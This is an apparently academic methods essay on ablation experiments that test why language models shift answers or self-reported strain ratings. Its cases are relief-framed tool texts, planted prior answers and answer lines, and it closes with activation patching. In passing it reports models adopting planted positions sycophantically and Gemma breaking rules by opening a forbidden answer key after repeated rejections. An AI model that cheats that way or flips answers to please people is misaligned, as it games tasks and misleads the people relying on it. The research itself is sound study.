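Changing the channel can also change how strong the evidence is. Shapira and colleagues gave four models a wrong answer, either directly from a lookup tool the model had called or in a user's report of what the tool had returned. Most of the models shifted nearly as much for the report as for the tool's response. Both a model that treats users' reports as accurate and one that simply anchors on the answer should do this. Varying the source's stated accuracy separates the two, because it should affect how far the first model shifts but not the second.

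An ablation can test lexical priming by jumbling the tool description so that it keeps "neutral" and "baseline" but no longer describes what the tool does, or by paraphrasing it so that it still indicates relief without using either word. Both tests are imperfect, because jumbled text may look like a malfunction, which could itself affect a strain rating, and synonyms may prime much the same associations as the original words.

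A number is easier than a word to hold constant as an anchor while changing what the sentence means. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then repeated each dilemma with a position the model had not preferred, presented as the model's previous answer, as something to consider, or as a view that some people find reasonable. They counted how often the model then gave this position a higher probability than its original favourite. For GPT-4o, the rates were 90, 76 and 29 percent respectively. For GPT-5.4, they were 12, 85 and 7 percent.

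The planted number was the same in all three versions, so its presence alone cannot explain why the rates differ. GPT-4o responded most when told that the position was its own, as coherence maintenance predicts, while GPT-5.4 responded most when asked to consider the position, which is closer to what demand characteristics or plain instruction following would predict.

#### Separating demand from evidence

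Reversing the stated expectation isolates demand only if the tool's description stays the same and the experimenter states the hope for higher ratings elsewhere, such as in the system prompt. Rewriting the description to say that the tool raises strain also reverses the evidence. Coherence would then predict a higher rating too, because the model has called a tool described as raising strain.

Another approach is to change who will see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. A user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which counts against the explanation that the models were seeking the user's approval. A separate check confirmed that the models understood who the audience was and used this information when it mattered.

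The result is weaker evidence against demand characteristics in general, because the user's belief was still in the prompt and a model may also fit its answer to what a grader seems to expect. Both conditions also included a statement that only factual correctness would count, which might have suppressed approval-seeking.

#### Changing whose answer it is

Hiding the earlier answer cannot separate anchoring from coherence, so Kumaran and colleagues also attributed the answer to another model. Demand effects should mostly persist under either change. An exception is a before-and-after study, where a model that cannot see its first rating may not know which second rating would count as an improvement.

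Wang and Koch also varied the attribution, describing the planted position as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. GPT-4o adopted it in 91, 44 and 17 percent of trials, respectively, whereas simple anchoring predicts equal rates. GPT-5.4 rarely adopted the position, and attribution made little difference, with rates of 13, 11 and 8 percent.

*Who Flips?* (2026) compares two prompts that present a model with the same counterargument to its answer and differ only in that one says the model produced the argument in an earlier session. This addition raised the rate of changed answers in all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Coherence can therefore make a model less stable. The model had both its answer and the counterargument to be consistent with, and the attribution increased the counterargument's influence.

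Three of the changes are enough to tell the explanations apart: replacing the words, reversing the stated hope and letting the experimenter make the choice. Anchoring predicts that only replacing the words removes the shift. Demand predicts that only reversing the stated hope reverses the shift, and coherence predicts that only letting the experimenter choose removes it. Evidential use predicts that the shift survives all three changes. An insensitive experiment would show the same result, so evidential use needs a test of its own, such as raising and lowering the reliability of the source. Bayes' rule then predicts both the direction and the size of the shift, and Atwell and colleagues compare the observed shift with that prediction.

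### Two channels and their interaction

Real prompts usually combine several cues, so an ablation has to measure how they act together. Take a tool's description and its response. Let *d* be 1 when the description has its original wording and 0 when a neutral text replaces it, and define *r* in the same way for the response. *Y*(*d*, *r*) is the average outcome in each of the four resulting conditions. The quantities that the experiment sets out to estimate, its estimands, are the effect of the description alone,

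$$Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$$

the effect of the description when the original response is also present,

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)$$

and the interaction,

$$Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

The interaction equals the second effect minus the first. If it is zero, the description has the same effect whether or not the original response is present.

The description is sufficient for a shift if adding it to an otherwise neutral prompt produces the shift, and necessary if removing it from the full prompt makes the shift disappear. These two experiments can have opposite results. The numbers below are invented. They are changes in a strain rating, which the full prompt lowers by 1.5 points in every row.

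| Invented pattern | *Y*(0,0) | *Y*(1,0) | *Y*(0,1) | *Y*(1,1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The channels add up | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Either channel is enough | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Both channels are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

An experimenter who tests only removals or only additions can wrongly conclude that the description has no influence. Removing it changes nothing when either channel is enough on its own, and adding it alone changes nothing when both are needed.

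In another experiment, Wang and Koch tested which part of "Note that your previous answer was X" made GPT-4o adopt the position, using "Note that" and "your" separately and together. The model adopted the position in 10.8 percent of trials with neither, 13.3 percent with "Note that" alone, 24.2 percent with "your" alone and 80.6 percent with both, so the effect came close to requiring both cues. Adding "your" to the sentence with neither cue raised the rate by 13 points, but removing it from the full sentence lowered the rate by 67, an interaction of about 54 points.

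#### Saturation

When either channel alone is enough, the result is a form of saturation. One cue moves the answer as far as it will go, so adding a second doesn't change it further.

An example in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) shows how saturation can hide a working part of a prompt. A puzzle asks how many hours some workers need, and an extra instruction tells the model to report a smaller number than it calculates. Deleting that instruction changed none of five sampled answers, which were all 1. But when the instruction stayed and the request to convert the result into hours was deleted, four answers were 60 and one was 30, apparently because the model had followed the instruction to go lower. The instruction presumably had no visible effect in the full prompt because there is no positive whole number below 1.

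Saturation also depends on the scale of measurement. Garcia crossed correct and wrong reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines, with 300 problems in each of the four conditions. When the answer line was correct, Qwen2.5-3B answered 100 percent of the problems correctly after correct reasoning and 95 percent after wrong reasoning. When the answer line was wrong, it answered 40 percent and 2 percent correctly. Correct reasoning therefore raised accuracy by 5 points with a correct answer line and by 38 points with a wrong one, an interaction of −33 points.

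There may be no interaction on the log-odds scale. A perfect score has no finite log-odds, but 300 correct answers out of 300 are compatible with a true rate of 99.8 percent. At that rate, correct reasoning would raise the log-odds by about 3.3 with a correct answer line and 3.5 with a wrong one. If the true rate were 99 percent, the increase with a correct answer line would be only 1.7. We can't tell from the data which rate is right. Accuracy had almost no room to rise with a correct answer line, so the small effect there is poor evidence that the model ignored the reasoning.

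The ends of a rating scale can also make an effect appear to saturate. If a model rates its strain at 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, the rating can drop by only one point, however many calming texts the model reads. An experimenter can check for this by starting from a higher rating. If two calming texts together then lower the rating more than either does alone, the earlier saturation came from the end of the scale.

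### Adding a third factor

Varying two channels of text cannot reveal coherence maintenance if the model makes the same choice in every condition, so the design also needs to vary who makes the choice. With three factors at two levels each, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) uses this layout for a system that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and switches three kinds of tool on and off in every combination. Switching off a tool in that study removes what the tool can do, whereas a channel ablation keeps the tool and changes only the text around it.

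Suppose a researcher repeats an experiment like Szeider's and adds the factor *c*, which is 1 when the model calls the tool and 0 when a program runs it automatically. The outcome is the change in the strain rating from just before the call to just after it. **All the numbers in this table are invented.**

| Description | Response | Model makes the call (*c* = 1) | Program makes the call (*c* = 0) |
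|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| relief | neutral | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| neutral | relief | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| relief | relief | −1.5 | −0.5 |

A study in which the model always makes the call would produce only the *c* = 1 column. In that column, the relief description lowers the rating by 1.2 points, the relief response lowers it by 0.3, and the two do not interact. Because the description also suggests what rating should follow a reset, the researcher may well conclude that the model is responding to demand characteristics.

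The *c* = 0 column contradicts this. When the program runs the tool, the same description lowers the rating by only 0.2 points. Yet it implies the same expected rating and makes the same claim about the tool, so neither demand nor evidential use predicts such a large reduction. The relevant estimand is the difference between the description's effects under the two kinds of call:

$$[Y(1,r,1) - Y(0,r,1)] - [Y(1,r,0) - Y(0,r,0)] = -1.2 - (-0.2) = -1.0$$

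It is the same with either response. Of the 1.2 points that looked like demand, 1.0 depends on the model having chosen a tool for relief, as coherence maintenance predicts. The effect of the response is 0.3 points whoever makes the call, so coherence with the call does not explain it. If the two columns had been identical, the researcher could have set aside coherence with the call and then reversed the stated expectation.

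#### Making the two kinds of call comparable

A model may call a relief tool mainly when its rating is unusually high, and unusually high ratings tend to fall again anyway. A program on a fixed schedule would more often run the tool when the rating is closer to normal. To avoid this difference, the researcher can copy a conversation up to the call and continue it in all eight ways, with only the tool's description replaced at the top. The earlier turns and the rating before the call are then identical.

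In half of these versions, the researcher has to write the model's call into the assistant turn, which may understate the effect of a real choice. Khullar and colleagues found that models favoured an action most when they had just generated it themselves, and less or not at all when another model or a person had generated it.

A message announcing that a program ran the tool is also new text, which may change the ratings. Any change that doesn't depend on the description cancels out of the estimand. The message might still strengthen demand, since a treatment looks more like a test when the experimenter applies it than when the model picks it. Stronger demand would make the description's effect larger in the *c* = 0 column, so it could not produce the small effect in the example.

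The number of runs needed depends on the comparison. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point and each condition has 50 independent runs. The effect of the description in one column, with one response, then has a standard error of 0.2. The estimand above has a standard error of 0.28 for a single response and 0.2 when averaged over both, so a value of −1.0 would be easy to distinguish from zero. The three-way interaction has a standard error of 0.4. The 50 runs should start from 50 different conversations, because repeating one conversation with little or no random sampling gives nearly the same answer each time.

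### A channel is not a mechanism

An ablation can show that a sentence causes an effect without showing how. "Most users report a strain of 2 after a reset" contains a number to copy, an expected result and a claim about the tool, and deleting the sentence removes all three. Replacing it with "You are number 2 in the queue" would keep only the number, while replacing it with "Most users report less strain after a reset" would keep the expected result and the claim.

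Researchers often test which parts of a written solution a model uses by inserting errors into one part and measuring how far accuracy falls. In Garcia's work on answer lines, errors in the last third of the solutions reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97 to 21 percent, while errors in the first or middle third made almost no difference. The last third also contained the line that stated the answer, which could explain the drop even if the crucial reasoning did not come last. After Garcia removed that line, errors in the same place reduced accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent.

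He then tried the reverse on 60 synthetic problems whose solutions did not state an answer. The model solved 5 problems when given no solution, 10 when given the reasoning alone, and 34 when a correct answer line was added to the same reasoning. When the added line was wrong, the model gave that wrong answer on 37 problems and the correct answer on none.

The prompt now contained the answer, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the model reasoned better. It also does not show why the model used the line. The model may have copied the nearest number, which would be anchoring, or trusted a solution that stated its own result, which would be evidential use. Garcia also considers a learned habit of treating final answers as authoritative, a tendency to complete a familiar format, and extra weight on recent text.

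Two of his other tests narrow the options slightly. A version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training followed wrong answer lines on 90 percent of problems, compared with 59 percent for the instruction-trained version, so learning to follow instructions cannot be the main cause. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong line about as often after its own correct reasoning (69 percent of cases) as after a solution from the dataset (63 percent). If it strongly favoured consistency with its own reasoning, it should have followed the wrong line less often after that reasoning. But the line came at the end of the model's own solution, and the model may have treated it as its own conclusion, so a preference for coherence could also have favoured following it.

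Garcia concludes that the answer line is both necessary and sufficient for the pattern. He infers necessity from removing the line from school maths problems, and sufficiency from adding it to the synthetic ones. Using the same problems with and without the line, each with correct and with faulty reasoning, would test both claims together. When the line stated the correct answer to a synthetic problem, the model still failed to give that answer 43 percent of the time, so "sufficient" can only mean that the line has an effect on its own.

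### Controls and comparisons that mislead

A replacement text can have effects of its own. Garcia first replaced the answer line with the seemingly harmless "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen2.5-7B then put the wrong sign on 94 of 100 answers, such as −260 instead of 260. Inserting errors into the end of the solution raised accuracy from 6 percent to 16 percent. With a blander replacement, accuracy was still only 27 percent, compared with 61 percent for the original line.

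A replacement can also keep part of the cue it is meant to remove, and the ablation will then underestimate the channel's effect. Szeider's neutral description, for instance, still offers the model a reset and a fresh start. Using several replacements and checking that their results agree is safer. The experimenter can also apply Orne's check to each replacement by asking a model in a new conversation what rating the text suggests.

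To find out whether one channel matters more than another, an experimenter has to test the difference between their effects. Researchers often test each effect for statistical significance instead, which can mislead. Suppose the description lowers a rating by 0.5 points and the response lowers it by 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the first effect is significant at the 5 percent level. But the difference between them is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.28 if the estimates are independent, so the data are not good evidence that the description matters more.

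Across four models, Wang and Koch found that removing "your" from the full sentence significantly reduced how often models adopted the planted position, while removing "Note that" did not (*p* = 0.21). They conclude that the effect depends on "your", but the evidence for this is weak because each shortened sentence was compared only with the full one. A direct test would compare the sentence that has only "your" with the one that has only "Note that".

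Pooling the four models adds to the problem. For GPT-4o, removing "Note that" lowered the rate from 80.6 to 24.2 percent. For Qwen-3.7-Max, the rate was about the same with "your" alone (35.8 percent) as with both (32.5 percent). Neither made much difference for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4o also contributed only 31 trials with the full sentence, compared with 120 for each of the other versions, so the model most sensitive to "Note that" had the least weight in the pooled rate for that sentence.

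An average across models can hide large differences between them. On the same test in Garcia's study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model followed the wrong answer line on 59 percent of problems, the 14-billion model on 6 percent and the 32-billion model on 1 percent. The average, 22 percent, is far from all three results. An ablation should therefore report all its conditions for each model before combining any of them. Garcia did not test the largest current models, so his results are weak evidence about how they would behave.

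A before-and-after comparison instead misses any influence that is constant throughout the conversation. Suppose a model would otherwise rate its strain at 5, but a calming tool description at the top of the prompt lowers every rating to 4. The rating is then 4 both before and after the tool call, so the measured change is zero even though the description lowered both ratings by a point.

A drop at the moment of the call must therefore involve something that changes then, such as the tool's response, the record of the call, or a claim in the description that becomes relevant only once the tool has run. Lexical priming by the description alone does not easily explain the drop, since the same words were already there when the model gave its earlier rating. To measure the constant influence of those words, the experimenter has to compare ratings across conversations with different descriptions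 before any tool call.

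## The relief-framed tool experiment and what its ablation shows

Szeider tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model called tools in a loop, reading each response before making the next call. It had to submit data that would pass validation, but the submission tool rejected every attempt with a new requirement. The models were not told that the task was impossible, and none of the 200 runs succeeded.

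In every tool call, the model had to include a short label for its "current processing state" and a strain rating from 1 (at ease) through 4 (moderate strain) to 7 (maximum distress). It wrote the rating before it saw the tool's response. Szeider compared the rating in a call to the reset tool with the rating in the next call, whichever tool that was.

In the control condition, a tool for checking the system's status replaced the reset tool. Two ablation conditions kept the reset tool but swapped one of its texts, either the response or the description, for a plainer version. Each model completed ten runs per condition, and runs in the main comparison averaged about 50 calls. The table gives the main phrases from each text.

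| | Relief version | Plain replacement | Control tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | resets the state "to baseline"; for "elevated processing strain or resistance"; leaves "a neutral processing state" | "Reset system processing state"; "get a fresh start" | "Check system status and diagnostics" |
| Response | "Processing state reset complete. System returned to baseline." | "Processing state has been reset. Continue with your task." | "System operational. All services running normally." |

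The paper's abstract quotes the tool's description as "clears internal buffers and restores equilibrium", but neither "buffers" nor "equilibrium" appears in the full description that the paper prints.

Across 283 uses of the relief version, the strain rating fell by an average of 1.17 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.39. The drop often lasted. Opus averaged 4.00 at the reset call, 2.55 at the next call and 2.67 five calls after the reset. Grok's average fell from 4.52 to 3.14, then rose to 3.84 five calls after the reset. But Grok used the tool in about a third of its calls, so another reset usually fell within those five.

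The labels changed less than the numerical ratings. Positive labels such as "calm" rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent and negative ones such as "frustrated" fell from 11.1 to 9.5 percent, but the change was not significant (*p* = 0.46). The evidence for an effect therefore comes from the numerical ratings.

### The ablation, model by model

The table shows the average change in the strain rating after each version of the tool, with the margin of the 95 percent confidence interval.

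| Model | Full relief version | Relief description only | Relief response only | Control tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 ± 0.30 | −0.49 ± 0.32 | 0.00 ± 0.25 | −0.08 ± 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 ± 0.28 | −1.14 ± 0.21 | −0.90 ± 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 ± 0.46 | −1.65 ± 0.44 | −1.61 ± 0.47 | −0.30 ± 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 ± 0.34 | −1.59 ± 0.68 | −0.63 ± 0.25 | −0.57 ± 0.47 |

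For GPT-5.1, the relief description alone produced the whole drop and the relief response alone produced none. But the drop was small and did not significantly exceed the change after the control tool (*p* = 0.13). Szeider attributes its size to the model's low ratings, which averaged 2.08 at the reset call and so could fall by only 1.08 points on average. The drop was 35 percent of the possible fall, not far below the 39 percent for Grok, 42 percent for Gemini and 49 percent for Opus.

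For Opus, both the description and the response seem to affect the rating. Each lowered it when the other was plain, and together they lowered it further. The description had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.087).

Gemini's rating fell by about the same amount in all three reset conditions, so its results don't suggest that the description matters more than the response. Grok's results do suggest this, because its rating fell by 1.59 points with only the relief description and by 0.63 with only the relief response. The difference is significant (*p* = 0.015), and the 0.63-point drop is close to the drop after the control tool.

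Szeider concludes that the description is the primary driver. That is a fair reading of the results for GPT-5.1 and Grok and a tentative one for Opus, but the Gemini results don't support it. The pooled drop of 1.29 points for the relief description alone hides these differences, and 176 of the 294 uses behind it came from Grok.

#### The missing condition

No condition combined the plain description with the plain response. The control cannot replace this fourth combination, because the status tool has a different name and is not presented as a reset. Without it, nobody can calculate the interaction between the description and the response.

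If the effects of the texts were additive, the missing result would equal the change with the relief description alone, plus the change with the relief response alone, minus the change with both. This gives −0.11 for GPT-5.1, −0.56 for Opus, −1.74 for Gemini and −0.84 for Grok.

On that assumption, a reset tool without any relief wording would lower Gemini's rating at least as much as the original did, and the whole drop would come from the idea of a reset or the act of calling the tool. Alternatively, the plain tool might have no effect, and either relief text might be enough to produce the full drop. Ten more runs of Gemini could probably distinguish these two outcomes, since the predicted ratings differ by more than 1.5 points.

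### The instruction to ignore the framing

In another condition, Szeider kept the full relief version and added an anti-framing instruction to the system prompt, telling the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to treat words such as "strain", "equilibrium" and "baseline" in the tool texts as cosmetic.

In the main analysis, Gemini's rating still fell by 2.41 points after a reset. Counting every use equally gives a smaller drop of 1.71, because one run with almost no change supplied 17 of the 45 uses. Grok's rating fell by 1.12 points. Neither result differed significantly from the same model's drop without the instruction. GPT-5.1 used the tool only 16 times, too few for a reliable estimate. Opus, which used the tool about 30 times in the original condition, did not use it at all.

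Szeider takes the persistence in Gemini and Grok as evidence against simple instruction following. The evidence from Grok is weak because its rating also fell by 0.57 points after the control tool. The excess over that fall is about 0.55 points, with a standard error of about 0.3, and no condition combined the anti-framing instruction with the control tool. Gemini's result is stronger, but it does not rule out demand characteristics, since an instruction to ignore a cue does not reliably remove its influence.

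The instruction is a better test of whether a model uses the context as evidence. It states that the tool's language "does not indicate any change to your processing state", so a model that lowered its rating only because it believed the tool's description should no longer do so. Gemini still lowered its rating. Reasonable use of the context is therefore unlikely to fully explain the drop, unless Gemini trusted the tool's response more than the system prompt.

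Opus's refusal to use the tool provides an accidental test of lexical priming. In all ten runs, the prompt included the relief description but the model did not call the tool. Its average rating was 3.53, close to the 3.65 in the control condition and well above the 3.01 in other runs where it did use the tool. The calming words apparently had little effect without a tool call. However, an instruction to rate according to task outcomes could have raised the ratings and hidden a calming effect.

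### From the description to a mechanism

Szeider uses the ablation to choose among the three explanations. He argues that anchoring predicts the response should drive the effect, because the response contains priming words such as "baseline". Since the description mattered more, he considers the result more consistent with demand characteristics or coherence maintenance. The objections that follow come from checking this argument against the tool texts and results he reports, and are not in his paper.

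The relief description also contains "baseline" and "neutral", so a simple count of calming words gives no reason to expect more anchoring from the response than from the description. Szeider himself locates the priming words in the description when he introduces anchoring as a possible explanation. Anchoring would favour the response if words had more influence the closer they were to the rating, but he does not make that argument.

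The timing of the drop is a better argument against anchoring, because the description's words were already in the prompt when the model gave the earlier rating. With the relief description and the plain response, the only new text between the two ratings is the model's own call and the statement that the processing state has been reset. One of these must increase the description's effect on the rating. Priming could still contribute, because the call repeats the tool's name, reset_state, shortly before the next rating.

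#### What the plain texts still suggest

The plain response still reports a reset, and the plain description still offers a fresh start. Both also refer to the "processing state", which the system prompt asks the model to describe in its label. So in every reset condition, the model is told that the tool changed the state it is asked to describe.

A reader could guess from any of these versions that strain should be lower after a reset. The ablation compares strong suggestions of relief with weaker ones, so it cannot show how ratings would change without a suggestion. Gemini's three results were nearly identical, as one would expect if the weaker suggestion were already enough for that model.

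#### The model's own call

Coherence maintenance is one of the two explanations Szeider favours. The ablation is compatible with it but does not test it, because he never varied the channel it depends on. In every condition, the model chose to make the call, and the call stayed in the conversation along with the model's earlier labels and ratings.

Consistency with the model's earlier ratings would keep the new rating high, but consistency with having just used a remedy would lower it. After several resets, the model might also be continuing the conversation's repeated pattern of high rating, reset and lower rating. The effect does not seem to depend on this pattern, because the first reset in a run lowered the rating slightly more than later ones did in all four models, though none of the differences was significant. For Grok, the first reset lowered the rating by 1.80 points and later ones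 by 1.35.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, ran the kind of ablation that Szeider's study lacks. They gave Gemma 3 27B impossible number puzzles, rejected every answer, and had another model score the frustration in its replies from 0 to 10. By the fifth turn, about 80 percent of replies scored 5 or higher. When they replaced each of Gemma's earlier replies with a note that the response had been omitted, the figure was about 14 percent.

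Gemma's own outputs evidently amplified its expressions of frustration. However, deleting them also deleted the record of what the model had tried, so consistency may not be the only reason frustration fell. Soligo and colleagues also put the whole history into one user message, with Gemma's replies introduced as its previous responses. Frustration was about as high as in the normal format, so the role marker was not essential.

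Relief text can also work when the model has not chosen a remedy. Soligo and colleagues added reassuring sentences to the user's messages, and Gemma's average frustration in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ben-Zion and colleagues, in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts partly reversed the rise. Coherence with a tool call cannot explain either result. But some of the reassurances told Gemma that it was calm or should stay positive, which is a much more direct cue than the description of an optional tool.

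### High ratings at the moment of the call

The relief description includes an invitation to use the tool when the model notices elevated strain. If the model follows it, it will call the tool when its rating is unusually high, and the rating may then fall through regression to the mean, since extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The invitation might also raise the rating. A call to a strain-relief tool looks pointless next to a rating of 1, so the model may write a higher number to fit the call. Part of the measured drop would then be the rating returning to its level before that increase.

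Ratings from just before the call would show whether this happened. If the rating jumped at the call and then returned to its previous level, the tool brought no relief. Szeider tabulates average ratings only from the call onwards, but he plots one complete run, from Grok. Its ratings climb during the failed submissions before a reset, so the call did not create all of the strain in that run. Every run should be checkable this way without new data, since each call came with a rating.

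For Opus, the choice of baseline greatly changes how much of the drop counts as a return from an unusually high rating to an ordinary one. Its rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 after a reset. Measured against its average of 3.01 over all the runs with the relief tool, two thirds of the drop is a return to normal. But if the tool really lowers ratings, it also lowers that average. Measured against the control average of 3.65, the share is only a quarter.

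#### The comparison with the control tool

Szeider argues against regression to the mean as the explanation because the models also chose when to use the status tool, yet their ratings fell more after the reset tool. This argument depends on the models having used both tools at similar levels of strain, but only the reset tool's description mentions strain, while the status tool is for checking that the system works. The paper does not report the models' average ratings when they called the status tool, and Opus called it only ten times.

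Regression to the mean also predicts that the description will matter more than the response, because the invitation is part of the relief description and absent from the plain one. Grok's results fit this prediction, since its drop shrank from 1.38 to 0.63 points when the plain description replaced the relief one. Gemini's results don't fit, since its rating fell 1.61 points with the plain description and it used that version 72 times, compared with 29 for the full relief version.

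A comparison of whole runs is less vulnerable to this problem, because it does not start from the rating at a reset. Szeider measured how far ratings rose from the first ten calls to those after the fortieth. The rise was smaller with the reset tool than with the status tool in every model:

| Model | Rise with reset tool | Rise with status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 1.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.65 | 1.60 |
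| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 | 1.26 | 2.78 |

Grok used about a third of its calls for resets but only a tenth for status checks, so it received fewer rejections with the reset tool. This may explain part of its smaller rise. GPT-5.1 used the two tools about equally often, for 13.0 and 12.6 percent of its calls, so it must have received a similar number of rejections with each.

GPT-5.1's gap of 1.27 points is more than three times its immediate drop after a reset. The relief tool may therefore have influenced this model throughout the run, an effect that comparing two adjacent ratings would mostly miss. The result is tentative because it rests on ten runs per condition. The experiment also cannot isolate the cause, because the two tools differ in name, description and response.

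### A changed report or a changed state

If a demand cue in the description caused the drop, it would still be unclear whether the cue changed only the rating or changed something else in the model that the rating then reflected. Szeider calls the first an unfaithful report and the second a faithful report of a state that the text had altered. He compares the second to a placebo effect, in which a patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really be in less pain because the expectation of relief reduced it.

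Anchoring, demand characteristics and coherence maintenance could each explain why the rating falls. The placebo question is whether anything else changes with it, and all three explanations are compatible with either answer. A demand cue, a priming word or the model's own tool call could change only the number the model writes, or it could alter the processing behind both the rating and the next submission. Identifying the sentence that lowers the rating would not settle the question, as Szeider recognises, because placebos in people also work through descriptions.

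Szeider (2026) says in the lecture slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* that behavioural data alone cannot distinguish the two possibilities. That is true of the ratings, but other behaviour could provide some evidence. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B opportunities to break rules after seven rejections or seven neutral replies. It misbehaved in 65 percent of cases after the rejections and 49 percent after the neutral replies, and most of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key.

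A researcher could check whether a relief tool lowers this kind of misbehaviour along with the strain rating. If only the rating fell, that would suggest the model was reporting its strain unfaithfully. A fall in both would suggest a broader change, though the words "start fresh" in the tool's description might change the model's behaviour without changing its strain.

Different signs of strain do not always change together. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more workload and negative affect on questionnaires as difficulties accumulated, but language expressing strain appeared in only 7 of the 720 coded cells. Szeider's own labels also changed less than the ratings. This does not refute the placebo reading, since a state might affect one measure without affecting others, but a lower rating is weak evidence of a wider change.

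*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which a report counts as introspection only if it depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. Szeider's ratings do not demonstrate this, because anyone who had read the tool's description and seen the call could have predicted a lower number. A real placebo effect would be just as predictable, so failing to meet the condition does not show that only the ratings changed.

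Szeider's practical conclusion does not depend on the answer. A rating that drops while the task is still impossible is not evidence of progress on the task. The rating may still have been a reasonable response, since the tool was described as resetting the state that the model had to report. Szeider accepts that, if the placebo reading is correct, the report may be accurate and the weakness is that irrelevant text can change the state.

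### Conditions that would decide between the explanations

The most basic additions to the experiment are the missing combination of plain description and plain response, and a tool with no stated benefit. This tool could be called "procedure 4", be described as running procedure 4, and return a message that procedure 4 is complete. If ratings still fell after it, the cause would be the call itself or the short break from rejections. A version of the relief description without the invitation to use the tool under strain would show how much that invitation raises the rating at the call.

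Four further changes would distinguish between the explanations. Each should start from copies of the same conversation, cut off just after a rejection. The table shows how each change would affect the drop if a single explanation accounted for all of it.

| Added condition | Anchoring | Demand | Coherence | Evidential use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool loads a "baseline" colour scheme in "neutral" tones, and its response repeats these words | stays | disappears | disappears | disappears |
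| A program runs the original reset tool | stays | stays | shrinks or disappears | stays |
| The system prompt says the researchers hope for higher ratings after a reset | stays | shrinks or reverses | stays | stays |
| The system prompt says the reset works in nine sessions out of ten, or in only one | same in both | possibly larger at nine | same in both | much larger at nine |

The last change does not fully separate evidential use from demand, because a more reliable tool also implies a lower expected rating. Combining it with the researchers' stated hope would help. If the tool's reliability changed the drop and the stated hope did not, evidential use would be the better explanation. The program-run condition tests only coherence with the call. Testing coherence with the earlier ratings would require replacing them with "xx".

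In another useful condition, the same model would start a new session, read the conversation up to the next rating as a record of some other agent, and predict that agent's rating. If these predictions fell by as much as the original ratings, the effect would not require the model to treat the tool call as its own. The same model has to give both the ratings and the predictions, because models differ greatly in how they rate a transcript. In Szeider's slides, GPT-5 scored a Gemini session at 1.0 on a ten-point scale for signs of experience, while Gemini scored it at 8.3.

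Ten runs per condition would be too few for some of these comparisons. If results varied between runs as much as Gemini's average drop did, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 0.33 points, so the experiment would often miss a true difference of half a point. With 50 runs per condition, the standard error would be about 0.15 points.

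## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments so far change the text and measure the answer. With an open-weight model, a researcher can also keep the text fixed and change the numbers the model computes from it. This can show how a cue affects the answer and whether two cues do so through the same computations.

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Activations are the values the model computes for a particular prompt.

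### Patching and ablation

Activation patching moves one activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on prompt A, for example a conversation with a planted Yes, and save its activations.
2. Run it on prompt B, which is identical except for a planted No.
3. During the second run, overwrite one activation with the saved value and let the model finish.
4. Measure how far the answer moves toward the answer under A.

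If *Y* is the outcome, such as the log-odds of a later answer, the share of the effect that the patch recovers is

$$\text{share} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_B}{Y_A - Y_B}$$

Suppose the log-odds are 2 under A, −1 under B and 1.4 after the patch. The patch then closes 2.4 of the 3 points between the prompts, a share of 80 percent. A patch changes a single component, whereas rewriting a prompt changes everything the model computes from the new words. A large share shows that the difference between the prompts can affect the answer through that component. The shares of different components need not add up to 100 percent, because some components duplicate or counteract others.

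A model can have over a thousand attention heads and far more connections between components, so patching each one separately takes a long time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_A - a_B) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is an activation, and the derivative is the rate at which the outcome changes for small changes in *a*. This estimate makes it practical to search the whole model, but it can be wrong when the actual change in the activation is large. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the derivative over several steps between the two prompts.

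Directional ablation removes one kind of information from an activation. A direction is a vector *u* of length 1, and the ablation replaces each activation *h* with

$$h - \left[(h \cdot u) - m\right] u$$

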